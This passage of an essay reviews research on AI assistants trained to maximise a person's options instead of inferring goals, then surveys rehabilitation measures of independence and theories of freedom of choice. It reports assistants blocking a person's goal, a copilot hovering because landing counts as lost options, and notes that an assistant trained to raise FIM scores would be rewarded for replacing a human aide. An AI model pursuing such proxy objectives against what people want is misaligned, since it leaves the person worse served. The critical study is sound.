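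The failures all happened in much the same way. The assistant misjudged the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited. Since the person had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more about the goal, and both did nothing until time ran out. An empowerment assistant would move the block, because a person standing next to it has fewer places to go. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

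The trap depends partly on the simulation's design. A real person would point at the block or shout. A more careful goal-inference assistant could also avoid putting blocks on any square that might be the goal. The experiment shows that acting on a bad guess can be worse than not guessing, but not that every assistant that estimates goals will act so rashly.

The result also depends on the number of blocks in the puzzle. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the test with two, five, seven and ten blocks. With two blocks, Du and colleagues' method eventually matched the newer method based on effective empowerment. In the harder versions, it did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random, while the newer method did much better.

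### A copilot for landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues also tested their approach on 20 people, aged 21 to 49, who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game is hard because the craft drifts and the player has to react quickly. A software copilot could change the player's commands. It had data on the craft's movement and the player's last 20 commands, but not on the location of the flags.

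Each participant practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, without knowing how they differed. One copilot was trained without any empowerment term. The other was trained with an added bonus for the variance substitute, which is high when the craft could end up in many different places. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots so that practice would not favour either one.

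Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the bonus, a highly significant difference (p < 0.0001). But both versions earned reward in training for landing between the flags, even though neither could see the flags. The study therefore tested whether an empowerment bonus improves an assistant that is already rewarded for the right result, and left untested whether empowerment is enough by itself.

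The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, participants' average agreement that they had sufficient control was 4.7 with the bonus copilot and 3.6 with the other. The p-value was 0.025, which would usually count as significant. But the survey compared the copilots on seven statements, and making more comparisons increases the chance that one looks significant by luck. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.175. The only difference that remained significant was the bonus copilot's higher rating for making parts of the task easier.

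The players' comments help to explain this. The bonus copilot slowed and steadied the craft but gave them less control of the side thrusters. Most players still landed better with it, so the average rating of "control" may combine their loss of direct control with their improvement at landing.

When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the craft hovered and sometimes never landed. Du and colleagues attribute this to too much emphasis on stability. The formula also rewards staying in the air. A craft in mid-air can still reach many places, but landing ends the game and leaves nowhere to go, so the player's success counts as a loss of options.

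### When the goal is in a dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a related failure. In their gridworld, the agent that needs help, called the leader, has already learned to go to an apple. A second agent learns to maximise the leader's choice without any information about the apple.

In the first scenario, a door separates the leader from the apple, and it stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers learned to stand there when they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps. Helpers that looked only a short way ahead and gave later steps little weight did not, because opening the door does not expand what the leader can do in the next moment.

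In the second scenario, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow, dead-end passage. The leader can get it alone, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. The helper described earlier, which combined a short horizon with a strong concern for the future, blocked this passage by going to its mouth and staying there.

A longer horizon solved the problem because it let the helper account for the leader's ability to walk into a dead end and back out, so going in rules out few options. In this small grid, 12 steps covered everything. Ruth's kitchen has no such limit, and her robot's designers would have to choose a horizon without knowing whether it was long enough.

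Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method in the same two scenarios with horizons from 1 to 12. The helper opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and kept the passage clear only at 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 therefore passed both tests, and the method's default of 10 failed both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the variance substitute was partly measuring the helper's own options.

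The experimenters could tell which horizon was right because they knew where the apple was. Du and colleagues likewise chose the weight on their bonus by checking how often simulated pilots landed. An assistant may need no information about goals while running, but its designers used such information to set it up. To set up a robot for Ruth's home, designers would have to find out what she wants, or hope that settings that worked for other people also work for her.

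A longer horizon would not have stopped the hovering, because a landing cannot be undone. Many of the things people care about most are also irreversible. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' other experiments went better. In one, a leader and a helper had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. A helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that earned the same reward as the leader. In another, a helper shared out three types of resource between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of them. The consumers failed to get what they tried to consume 34% of the time when the helper acted at random,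 8% when it was trained on their actual preferences, and between 7% and 8% when it maximised their choice. So in small worlds, a helper that knows nothing about preferences can do about as well as one trained on them.

### A simulated cook

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested effective empowerment in a more complicated setting, the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkwardly shaped kitchen. The assistant moved ingredients and dishes around for a simulated person, a program trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The scores below are average game rewards in three kitchens.

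| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens. Reward inference, in which the assistant tries to work out the person's goal, was a weak baseline, since it did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Du and colleagues' method has nearly the same justification as effective empowerment but had the opposite effect on the person. It scored below the random assistant in all three kitchens, and in Cramped Room it almost stopped the cook from working.

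In one episode the paper describes from the Coordination Ring kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. The paper treats this as following the cook's lead. That suits a cook who had a reason for choosing the empty pot, but one who had overlooked the other pot would have been better off with a reminder.

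### An assistant for programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long block and then has to find and fix the part based on a wrong assumption.

The method trains an assistant to leave the real decisions to the programmer. It cuts off an existing program at a random place and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about what the programmer wants, so typing it gives them little influence over the result. The training data were 4,138 programming problems with solutions attempted by another language model, and nobody had to rate the suggestions.

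In simulated tests on 554 problems, with a language model in place of the programmer, the trained assistant had more than twice the success rate of the strongest alternative in one comparison. In a double-blind study that followed, 18 people each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was the trained assistant, and the other was the same language model without the special training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

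Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the alternative, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person versus 333, and they were about half as long. By these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. People seem to have liked being interrupted less. The study's main results do not include whether participants solved more problems with the trained assistant.

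The method also makes it harder to separate keeping options open from guessing. The assistant has no list of goals, but it predicts what the programmer will do next and does it for them. The paper suggests that other assistants could also automatically take any action that the person would predictably have taken. Ruth makes coffee for her friends every Thursday, so such an assistant might have it ready before she reached the counter. That would save her five minutes, but like carrying her down the hallway, it would do the task for her.

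### Who took part, and what counted as success

Only two of these experiments involved real people. In one, 20 people played a spacecraft game, and in the other, 18 wrote code. Neither paper describes its participants as disabled, and no participant used a physical robot. Du and colleagues suggest that their method could help people steer mobility devices or hold utensils steady, but they did not test either use.

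In every experiment, the researchers set the task and knew what counted as success: a square, a landing site, a served dish, or a program that passes its tests. This was a sensible way to test whether an assistant can help with a goal it hasn't been told, and several of the assistants could. But the experiments didn't measure whether the goal was worth having, so landing the spacecraft counted as a success even if the person didn't care about landing it.

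Other researchers have used empowerment to evaluate robots rather than train them. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how robots moving through simulated crowds affected pedestrians' influence over their own movements, and found significant differences between navigation methods. The score measures only influence, so a good result doesn't show whether more influence made anyone better off. Simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) also show that helping one person can disempower another.

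The simulated people never got tired or lost confidence, and the real participants spent minutes or hours with their assistants, while Ruth will live with hers for years. Whether she still makes the coffee in the second winter depends on things the researchers didn't record, such as how her shoulders feel by the afternoon and whether her friends still visit.

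## How rehabilitation science measures independence

Rehabilitation researchers generally treat participation in everyday life as the goal of their work, and value strength, skill and equipment as means to it. A therapist checking whether Ruth's robot arm had helped would come back after a few months and ask how she was spending her days. By this standard, the arm has helped a lot if her friends are coming for coffee again, but little if she can reach sixty more objects and still spends her weeks exactly as she did before.

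The view also holds that only Ruth can say which activities count. Of two people with the same injury and the same kitchen, one may badly miss cooking and the other may be glad to have given it up. Occupational therapists, who help people with everyday activities, ask them, because measuring their grip or logging their movements wouldn't show who misses cooking. As Ohno, Tomori and colleagues (2021) note in *Examining minimal important change of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, the World Federation of Occupational Therapists calls the outcomes of therapy "client-driven and diverse".

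In practice, therapists' instruments vary a great deal in how much they leave to the person, and two of the best known leave nothing.

### Scoring the help a person needs

Mahoney and Barthel published the Barthel Index in 1965. A rater scores ten activities: feeding, bathing, grooming, dressing, bowel control, bladder control, using the toilet, moving between bed and chair, getting about on level ground, and climbing stairs. In the Internet Stroke Center's version, *The Barthel Index* (2017), bathing and grooming are worth up to 5 points each, moving between bed and chair and getting about up to 15 each, and the other activities up to 10 each, for a maximum of 100. For dressing, a person scores 10 if independent, 5 if they need help but can do about half, and 0 if dependent.

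The guidelines tell raters to record what a patient does, not what the patient could do. A patient who uses aids can still count as independent, but one who needs any help from another person, even just someone standing by, counts as dependent.

Ruth, whose aide dresses her, scores 0 for dressing. A person who gets around in a wheelchair without help gets 5 of the 15 points for mobility, and anyone who can't climb stairs gets none of the 10 points for stairs. A wheelchair user who needs no one's help can therefore score at most 80.

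The Functional Independence Measure (FIM) is longer and finer. It has 18 items, of which 13 cover physical activities and five cover communication and thinking. Raters score each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 18 to 126. CMS's *IRF-PAI Training Manual* (2012), which the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services wrote for rehabilitation hospitals, defines the levels roughly like this:

| Score | What the patient needs |
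|---|---|
| 7 | No helper, no device and no more than a reasonable time |
| 6 | No helper, but a device, extra time or some concern for safety |
| 5 | A helper who supervises, prompts or sets things up |
| 4 | A helper, with the patient making at least 75% of the effort |
| 3 | A helper, with the patient making 50–74% of the effort |
| 2 | A helper, with the patient making 25–49% of the effort |
| 1 | A helper, with the patient making less than 25% of the effort |

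The important boundary is between 5 and 6. Someone who eats slowly with a special knife scores 6, while someone who eats quickly after another person has cut up the meat scores 5. This ranking makes sense for estimating how much staff time a patient will need, because using the knife takes none, but it makes less sense as a ranking of how well people live.

### How the FIM would score a robot

If Ruth's assistive arm lifted food to her mouth while she chose each bite, a rater using the FIM would first have to decide whether the arm counted as a device or a helper. If it is a device, she has no helper and scores 6, or 5 if the aide has to set it up. If it is a helper, she makes less than a quarter of the effort and scores 1. The manual's examples of eating devices are a long straw, a spork and a rocking knife, all of which the patient moves herself, so they don't show how to classify an arm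 that moves the food for her. A rater who followed the wording literally would probably choose 6, because the manual defines dependence as needing another person.

Under that answer, Ruth's total could rise by ten points if a machine replaced her aide, even though she would lose her say over the jumper and the shoes. She now directs an aide who dresses her, and she scores 1 for the upper body and 1 for the lower. With a machine that dressed her in a fixed order at a fixed time, she could score 6 on both. Training an assistant to raise FIM scores would therefore reward it for replacing her aide.

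The kitchen robots would not change either total, because the FIM's eating item begins once the meal is on the table and neither instrument covers making coffee.

CMS has since dropped the FIM from its hospital form, according to CMS's *Change Table Summarizing Updates to the IRF-PAI Version 3.0 Manual* (2019), but the form still distinguishes help from a device from help from a person. Under CMS's *IRF-PAI Manual* (2019), staff record a patient as independent in everyday activities before the illness or injury if the patient did them "with or without an assistive device" and without a helper.

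### When help counts as success

Two people can leave hospital with identical FIM scores, both needing help dressing, but one goes home to a daughter who will help and the other to an empty flat. In *Responsiveness, construct and criterion validity of the Personal Care-Participation Assessment and Resource Tool*, Darzins, Imms and colleagues (2015) criticise both the FIM and the Barthel Index because their scores don't show which activities will actually get done.

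Their own instrument has 16 items on self-care and 14 on domestic life. A therapist marks each one "OK by self", "OK with help" or "Not OK", taking into account whether help is available where the person lives. The first two score 0 and "Not OK" scores 1. Ruth, whose aide dresses her, would therefore score 0 for dressing, which means no restriction. Among 996 rehabilitation patients in Melbourne, higher independence on the FIM went with fewer unmet needs, but only loosely, with correlations of −0.52 for self-care and −0.32 for domestic life. A correlation of −1 would mean that one score could be calculated from the other. The therapist still decides what is "OK", so Ruth could get the same score if her aide put her in clothes she hated.

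The Assessment of Life Habits, which Fougeyrollas, Noreau and colleagues developed in Quebec, extends the list well beyond self-care. Its short form has 77 items in 12 areas, including housing, relationships, employment and recreation. Each item gets a score from 0 to 9 that combines difficulty with the type of help. An activity done easily and without help scores 9, one done easily with a device scores 8, and one done with difficulty and a device scores 6. An activity scores 1 if someone else does it for the person and 0 if nobody does it. The average excludes items that the person marks as not applicable. A separate five-point scale records how satisfied the person is.

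Making coffee scored 6 on the days Ruth managed it with the old controls, and scores 8 with the coffee robot. Being dressed by her aide scores 1, one point more than staying in her nightclothes. Even if she gave this arrangement full marks for satisfaction, the score would still be 1.

### Taking part by doing and by deciding

These scores reflect a disagreement about whether a person participates in an activity only by doing it herself (participation by execution) or also by directing others (participation by decision). Ruth might keep a garden by telling a neighbour's son which roses to cut and how far down. The garden is then her work in an ordinary sense, even though he does the cutting. The Barthel Index and the FIM give credit for execution and count delegation as dependence.

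Delegation has limits too. Ruth can't have someone else swim for her, and if she misses handling the coffee pot, having an aide serve her coffee won't replace that. Whether deciding is enough depends on the activity and what the person gets out of it, so an instrument that always preferred one form of participation would misjudge some people.

The Impact on Participation and Autonomy questionnaire (IPA) asks people to rate their chances of doing things the way they want, whether by themselves or through others. One item reads "My chances of getting around in my house where I want to are", with answers from very good to very poor. Lili and colleagues score the answers from 0 for very good to 4 for very poor, so a high score means poor autonomy. The items cover five areas: autonomy indoors, family role, autonomy outdoors, social life and relationships, and work and education. SCIRE Project's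 *Impact on Participation and Autonomy Questionnaire (IPAQ)* (2022), part of a Canadian collection of evidence on spinal cord injury, lists 39 items that take about 20 minutes to complete and gives the score for each area as the mean of its items.

Ruth could answer "very good" about getting washed and dressed as she wishes even if she does none of it herself. She could also answer "very good" about something she rarely does, because the questions are about her chances. This brings the IPA closer to the option-count view than the other instruments are, but the IPA measures her chances of living as she wants, and she rates them herself.

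Further questions ask how much of a problem the restrictions are, with answers coded as none, minor or severe (SCIRE Project, *Impact on Participation and Autonomy Questionnaire*, 2022). A person can therefore report that their chances of doing paid work are poor but that this isn't a problem for them. The list of topics is still fixed, and the questionnaire can't measure improvement beyond its best score. According to SCIRE Project, in a sample of 161 people with spinal cord injury, more than a fifth had the best possible score in every area. For them, the questionnaire couldn't register any improvement from a robot.

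### Autonomy and independence in 25 people

Lili and colleagues compared autonomy and independence in 25 adults in Gothenburg who had lived with a spinal cord injury for between one and 53 years. None was fully independent, and all could use their arms to some degree. Seventeen received assistance: nine from a family member, six from a personal assistant and two from home care. They measured autonomy with the IPA and independence with the Spinal Cord Independence Measure, which scores 19 daily tasks for a maximum total of 100.

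In the table, a positive correlation means that people with more independence tended to report more autonomy. (The published correlations are mostly negative because higher IPA scores mean less autonomy.) An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

| Area of autonomy | Self-care | Mobility | All daily tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 0.72* | 0.59* | 0.59* |
| Social life and relationships | 0.50* | 0.44* | 0.40* |
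| Outdoors | 0.48* | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Family role | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Work and education (18 people) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Inside the home, independence and perceived autonomy were quite closely related. People who needed more help with washing and dressing felt they had less say over when and how they moved about and looked after themselves, even though the questionnaire gives full credit for having things done by others. This counts against the view that independence is irrelevant to autonomy.

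The link was much weaker for family role, where 76% of participants reported some restriction. It was close to zero for work when all daily tasks were taken together. The sample was small, and the researchers calculated 45 correlations, including those with arm and hand function, so a couple of the weaker results may be due to chance. They also did not analyse how participants' surroundings affected their autonomy. Needing help may reduce a person's choices, or the help may come at hours that suit somebody else. A study comparing people who hire and direct their own assistants with people who take what a service offers could help separate the two explanations.

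### The independent living argument

Disabled activists in the United States made the second explanation the basis of a political movement in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1972 activists in Berkeley, California, opened a Center for Independent Living that disabled people ran themselves. According to DeJong's *Independent Living* (1979), rehabilitation professionals of the time attributed the problem to the patient's body and lack of skill, whereas the movement attributed it to barriers, inadequate support and dependence on those professionals.

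Activists count directing help as a form of independence because nobody does everything alone. People don't call a manager dependent because an assistant books her flights, or a homeowner dependent because he hires a plumber. Both decide what happens and can find someone else if the work is bad. A disabled person who recruits, instructs and can dismiss an aide is in the same position. On this view, she is dependent in the sense that should worry people only when an agency decides who comes and when she goes to bed.

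They also point out that doing things alone can take time and energy away from other activities. If Ruth spent two hours dressing herself every morning, her Barthel score would rise by ten points, but she might be too worn out to see anyone in the afternoon. With the aide, dressing takes twenty minutes and leaves her time and energy for the rest of the day. On this view, fixed checklists are based on a norm, that a good life is one lived without help, but are presented as neutral measurements.

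Defenders of the checklists can fairly reply that hospitals have to know how many hours of care a patient will need, and an interview about the patient's hopes won't tell them. Someone who can get out of bed alone is also safer when help fails, as it may if an aide falls ill or a council cuts the hours. These are good reasons to keep recording independence, but they don't show that more of it is always better for the person. Ruth could reasonably give some up for a free afternoon.

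### Letting the person set the goals

Kiresuk and Sherman introduced Goal Attainment Scaling in 1968 to evaluate mental health programmes. The person and the therapist agree on goals instead of using a list of activities. They describe five possible results for each goal, from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better), with 0 as the expected result. For Ruth, 0 might be making a pot of coffee for her friends every Thursday in under ten minutes, −1 could be managing it only every other week, and −2 could be not making coffee at all.

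The results combine into a single score:

$$T = 50 + \frac{10\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sqrt{0.7\sum_i w_i^2 + 0.3\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the result for goal $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which can reflect how much the goal matters. The 0.3 is an assumed average correlation between goals. A person who achieves exactly what was expected scores 50. If Ruth gives coffee a weight of 3 and answering emails a weight of 1, then does one level better than expected on coffee and one level worse on emails, the numerator is 20, the denominator is 3.44, and her score is 55.8.

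The weak point is that scores depend on where the therapist sets the expected result. A cautious therapist who sets it low will see higher scores than an ambitious one for the same progress. A company that sold robot arms and helped to write the goals would have an interest in setting them low.

### The COPM and Ruth's five activities

The Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM), which therapists use in more than 40 countries, leaves most of the assessment to the person. *Clinical Tools for Assessing One-Handed Skills in Children With Cerebral Palsy* describes the steps. The therapist first talks with Ruth about an ordinary day, then asks her to name things she wants, needs or is expected to do, but can't do, doesn't do or does in a way that doesn't satisfy her. Ruth rates the importance of each from 1 to 10 and chooses up to five. She then rates how well she does each of the chosen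 activities and how satisfied she is with that, also from 1 to 10, and repeats both ratings some time later.

Ruth names seven activities. Dressing is not among them, because the arrangement with her aide suits her. She gives a 3 to getting things out of the high cupboards and a 4 to wrapping presents, and drops both. These are her other five, with invented ratings from before she had the coffee robot and from six months afterwards:

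| Activity | Importance | Performance, before → after | Satisfaction, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making coffee for friends | 10 | 2 → 8 | 1 → 9 |
| Picking up her phone when it falls | 9 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Answering emails | 8 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 5 |
| Eating lunch without spilling | 8 | 4 → 5 | 3 → 5 |
| Watering the plants | 7 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Average | | 3.0 → 4.4 | 2.4 → 4.4 |

Her performance score has risen by 1.4 points and her satisfaction score by 2.0. She considers importance when choosing activities, but it isn't part of the averages, so the coffee counts for no more than the plants.

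If Ruth had tried the reach robot instead, it could have slowly fetched her phone from the floor. If her ratings for that task had risen from 3 to 6 on performance and from 2 to 6 on satisfaction, with nothing else changed, her averages would have risen by 0.6 and 0.8. Of the sixty newly reachable objects, only the phone affects her score. The COPM ranks the two robots in the opposite order from a count of outcomes because Ruth chose the activities it scores.

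Real patients' lists differ from the fixed ones in much the same way. The 97 hospital patients in Ohno and colleagues' study named 400 problems. Only 48% concerned personal care or moving about, which is roughly what the Barthel Index covers. A third concerned running a household, and 13% concerned leisure.

COPM ratings also correlate only weakly with independence scores. SCIRE Project's *Research Summary* (2022) gathers three comparisons in people with spinal cord injury. Among 41 patients in Vancouver, performance ratings correlated with the FIM's physical items at 0.45 on admission and 0.39 on discharge. The correlation with the Spinal Cord Independence Measure was 0.30 (not significant) in an Italian group of 39, and the correlation with another scale of daily tasks was only 0.07 in 56 people in Sweden. Supporters can take these weak correlations as a sign that the COPM measures something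 the checklists miss, but they must come partly from the method. Everybody lists what is going badly, so a person who needs hardly any help can start with ratings as low as Ruth's.

### How large a change counts

According to the COPM manual, a change of two points or more is clinically important. By that rule, Ruth's satisfaction has improved just enough and her performance has not, although she went from hardly making coffee to making it well. Her performance score is an average across all the activities she listed, so it doesn't show the full gain. If she had listed only the coffee and the phone, it would have risen by three points.

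Ohno and colleagues write that the method behind the two-point figure is unclear and the sample poorly described, so they estimated a threshold themselves. They interviewed 100 patients at rehabilitation hospitals in Tokyo twice, about a month apart, and also asked whether each problem had got better. They then looked for the rise in score that best separated patients who had improved from those who had not.

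The answer for performance depended on the statistical method, with three methods giving 1.75, 2.62 and 2.71 points from the same data. The third method overestimates the figure when most patients have improved, as 80 of the 97 analysed had, and correcting for this lowered it to 2.20. The corrected figure for satisfaction was 2.06. Both corrected figures are close to the manual's two points, and Ruth would fall short of both.

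Ruth would do better under the cut-offs in other papers. Eyssen and Oud, in *Responsiveness of the Canadian occupational performance measure*, found cut-offs between 0.9 and 1.9 points. *Changes in self-perceived performance and satisfaction with performance of daily activities*, a study of people with late effects of polio, used 1.4 for performance and 1.9 for satisfaction, and Ruth would meet both. Whether her robot counts as having made an important difference therefore depends on which cut-offs her therapist uses.

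The therapist should be cautious about Ruth's 1.4-point gain, because the 17 patients in Ohno and colleagues' study who reported no change also raised their performance ratings by an average of 1.4 points. With so few patients, that rise could be chance, or people may tend to give higher ratings the second time. *Linking Prioritized Occupational Performance in Patients Undergoing Spasticity-Correcting Upper Limb Surgery* reports a larger average rise of 2.4 points among 36 patients with spinal cord injury a year after the operation.

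In Ruth's case, the score for coffee is more informative than the average. Coffee is the activity she cares about most, and its score rose six points while her other scores barely rose, as one would expect from a machine that only makes coffee.

### When the person's yardstick moves

Ruth's ratings can change because the way she judges her activities has changed. Researchers call this response shift and distinguish three forms. Her internal standard may change, so that she rates lunch a 4 when she compares her life with what it was before the injury, and later a 6 when she compares herself with other people who use a robot arm. Her priorities may change, so that emails stop mattering once her sister starts to phone. Or the meaning of an activity may change, so that "making coffee" first means lifting the pot herself and later means having coffee ready when the doorbell rings.

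Patients often change how they understand an activity between interviews. Ohno, Oi and colleagues (2024), in *Response Shifts in the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, compared how 19 hospital patients in Japan described their chosen activities in a first and a second interview. Eighteen patients had shifted on at least one activity, and 46 of the 90 activities were affected. The researchers then asked the patients to rate those 46 activities again using their original understanding. The shift alone changed the rating by more than two points, the change that the manual treats as important, for 12 activities on performance and 14 on satisfaction, or roughly one in seven of all 90.

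People's choice of activities also changes. Ohno and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a study in which people completed the COPM twice, about a week apart, and only 66% of the problems they chose were the same.

To try to reduce response shift, therapists in the 2021 study wrote down who did the activity, when, where, why and how, and showed patients this description before they gave their second ratings. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this works. Therapists can also ask patients how they would now rate their earlier situation, but this relies on memory.

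The other reply is that some of these shifts are what rehabilitation hopes for. If Ruth comes to think of hosting as running the afternoon rather than carrying the cups, and enjoys her Thursdays again, her higher rating is not a mistake, but she might have come to see hosting that way without the robot. A comparison group would help show how much of the change to credit to the robot, because people without one adapt too. It wouldn't help with a person who has adapted by giving up. If Ruth had stopped thinking of herself as someone who has friends round, she might never have named the coffee in the first interview, and no later rating would have shown the loss.

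### Comparing one person with another

Ruth's 4.4 is hard to compare with a neighbour's 4.4, because the two people chose different activities and one may be a harsher judge. Some patients also struggle to express how they think they are doing as a number, and Ohno and colleagues note that this gets harder with age.

Therapists can answer that the COPM is meant for following one person over time, when the list and the judge stay much the same. Researchers can compare average changes between groups, because assigning the robot at random should spread harsh and lenient judges evenly. Neither answer helps an official who can fund only one device and has to choose between a robot arm for Ruth and a stairlift for the neighbour. Both people might gain two points, and the official could not tell from the scores which gain was worth more.

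The interview may also limit how freely people can describe what they do. *The Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM)* (2023), a critique of its use with Indigenous Peoples, argues that occupational therapy and its assessments rest on Euro-Western ideas of knowledge. Five of the measure's developers replied in McColl, Baptiste and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2024), whose subtitle calls the COPM "Culturally Sensitive by Design". Their reply has some support, because the person names the activities. But the therapist still sorts them under self-care, productivity and leisure, and records how well one individual performs each. A grandmother who thinks of cooking for a gathering as all three at once, and as something her family does together, would have to divide it into categories and separate her part from her family's to answer.

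## Counting or weighing options in theories of freedom

An official who can fund either Ruth's robot arm or her neighbour's stairlift might give up on their ratings and ask which device gives its user more freedom. Economists have studied questions like this since the 1980s. They call the options open to a person an opportunity set, or menu, and look for rules for deciding which of two menus offers more freedom of choice.

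In standard economics, a menu of options is as good as its best item. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, pointed out that a shopper would then count as equally well off if everything she could afford disappeared except the goods she was going to buy anyway. By the same reasoning, a robot that brought Ruth coffee whenever she wanted it and locked every other cupboard would leave her no worse off, as long as coffee was always her first choice. Sen thought that having the choice might matter in itself. Anyone who agrees needs a way to measure how much choice a menu offers.

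### Three axioms that lead to a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms that look hard to reject:

- A menu with one option offers no choice, so all one-option menus tie.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom. This is the independence axiom.

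They also assumed that the ranking is consistent, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that only one ranking satisfies all of this:

$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

Menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B exactly when it has at least as many options.

Ruth's kitchen shows why. By the first axiom, a menu of only coffee ties with a menu of only light bulbs. By independence, adding tea to both preserves the tie, so coffee and tea tie with light bulbs and tea. A menu of only tea also ties with a menu of only the fondue set, and adding light bulbs to both makes light bulbs and tea tie with light bulbs and the fondue set. Coffee and tea therefore tie with light bulbs and the fondue set, although the two menus share no options. Swaps like these make any two menus of the same size tie. When menus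 differ in size, the larger one ranks higher. Coffee and tea rank above coffee alone, so by independence coffee, tea and light bulbs rank above coffee and light bulbs, and each further option raises the ranking in the same way.

Pattanaik and Xu's summary calls this result "the naive principle of simply counting". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded the theorem as a sign that at least one axiom should be rejected. They suspected independence. In their example, a menu with only a train ties with a menu with only a blue car. If a red car is added to both menus, independence makes {train, red car} tie with {blue car, red car}, even though the first menu offers two means of transport and the second offers only cars of different colors.

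Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice applies the same rule to states of the world. Goal-attainment power reduces to that rule when every goal is certain to be attained, because under its neutrality axiom it doesn't matter which goals are attainable. Heitzig and Potham's robot would therefore have the same problem with the cars if its list of goals included a separate goal for each colour.

### Sen's objection

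Sen objected to a different axiom, the first, under which all menus with only one option offer equal freedom. Suppose you want to take the short walk home from the office. In one situation you may hop home on one leg but not walk, and in the other you may walk but not hop. Each menu has one option, so under the first axiom you are equally free in both. Sen found this absurd, because you want to walk and don't want to hop. The example also casts doubt on the second axiom, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

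A defender of counting can answer that neither situation involves any choice. Walking home is much better than hopping, but on this view it improves your evening without giving you more freedom. Van Hees likewise argues that preferences affect what a person's freedom is worth, but not how much of it they have. Sen himself separated the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to their well-being in his 1987 lecture, but he came to argue that freedom in any effective sense depends on what people want.

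Ordinary people seem to use both counting and weighing. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare 15 pairs of menus in a scenario about choosing hospitals. For each pair, participants said which menu gave more freedom of choice, which had the best option, and which was better overall. Most judged freedom by rules based on the number of options. When they judged which menu was better overall, rules based on the quality of the options were the most common, though people varied a lot.

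Participants still gave some weight to extra options. When they thought one menu offered more freedom but its best option was equal to or worse than the other menu's, they preferred the freer menu in 48% of cases, and more than 80% of participants did so at least once. The menus were short and abstract, and the choices had no consequences for participants. Still, the answers suggest that a count of options is close to what people mean by freedom of choice, and that most people would not want a helper to pursue only that.

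### Carter's case for counting

The philosopher Ian Carter gave the fullest defence of counting in his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*. Carter told Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard and do not define it in terms of other goods such as well-being. If we measured Ruth's freedom by how good her options were, then the claim "she is better off because she is freer" would be nearly circular.

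Carter argues that freedom has value apart from the value of any particular option. Similarly, people want money in the bank even when they have nothing in mind to buy, because they don't know what they will need. They also don't know what they will come to want, or which of their present aims will turn out to be mistaken. Ruth may take up watercolours next year, or a visiting niece may need the wrapping paper that Ruth never uses. If someone cuts Ruth's options down to those that look valuable today, she loses the chance to find out whether the others are valuable too. Carter builds here on Friedrich Hayek's argument that the most important uses of freedom are often ones that nobody could have predicted.

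This is close to the reasoning behind option-count objectives. It is a persuasive case for keeping options that have no obvious use, but less so for giving every option the same weight. As with the room full of light bulbs, a long menu of things that hardly anyone wants is less likely to contain what Ruth will want than a short menu of coffee and tea. Uncertainty supports an equal count only for someone who has no idea which wants are more likely, and almost everyone has some idea.

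Carter can reply that such odds measure how useful a menu is likely to be, not how free it leaves her. He can add that whoever estimates the odds gets to decide which of her freedoms are worth protecting. That is a serious worry about governments, and perhaps about a machine that millions of people will have at home.

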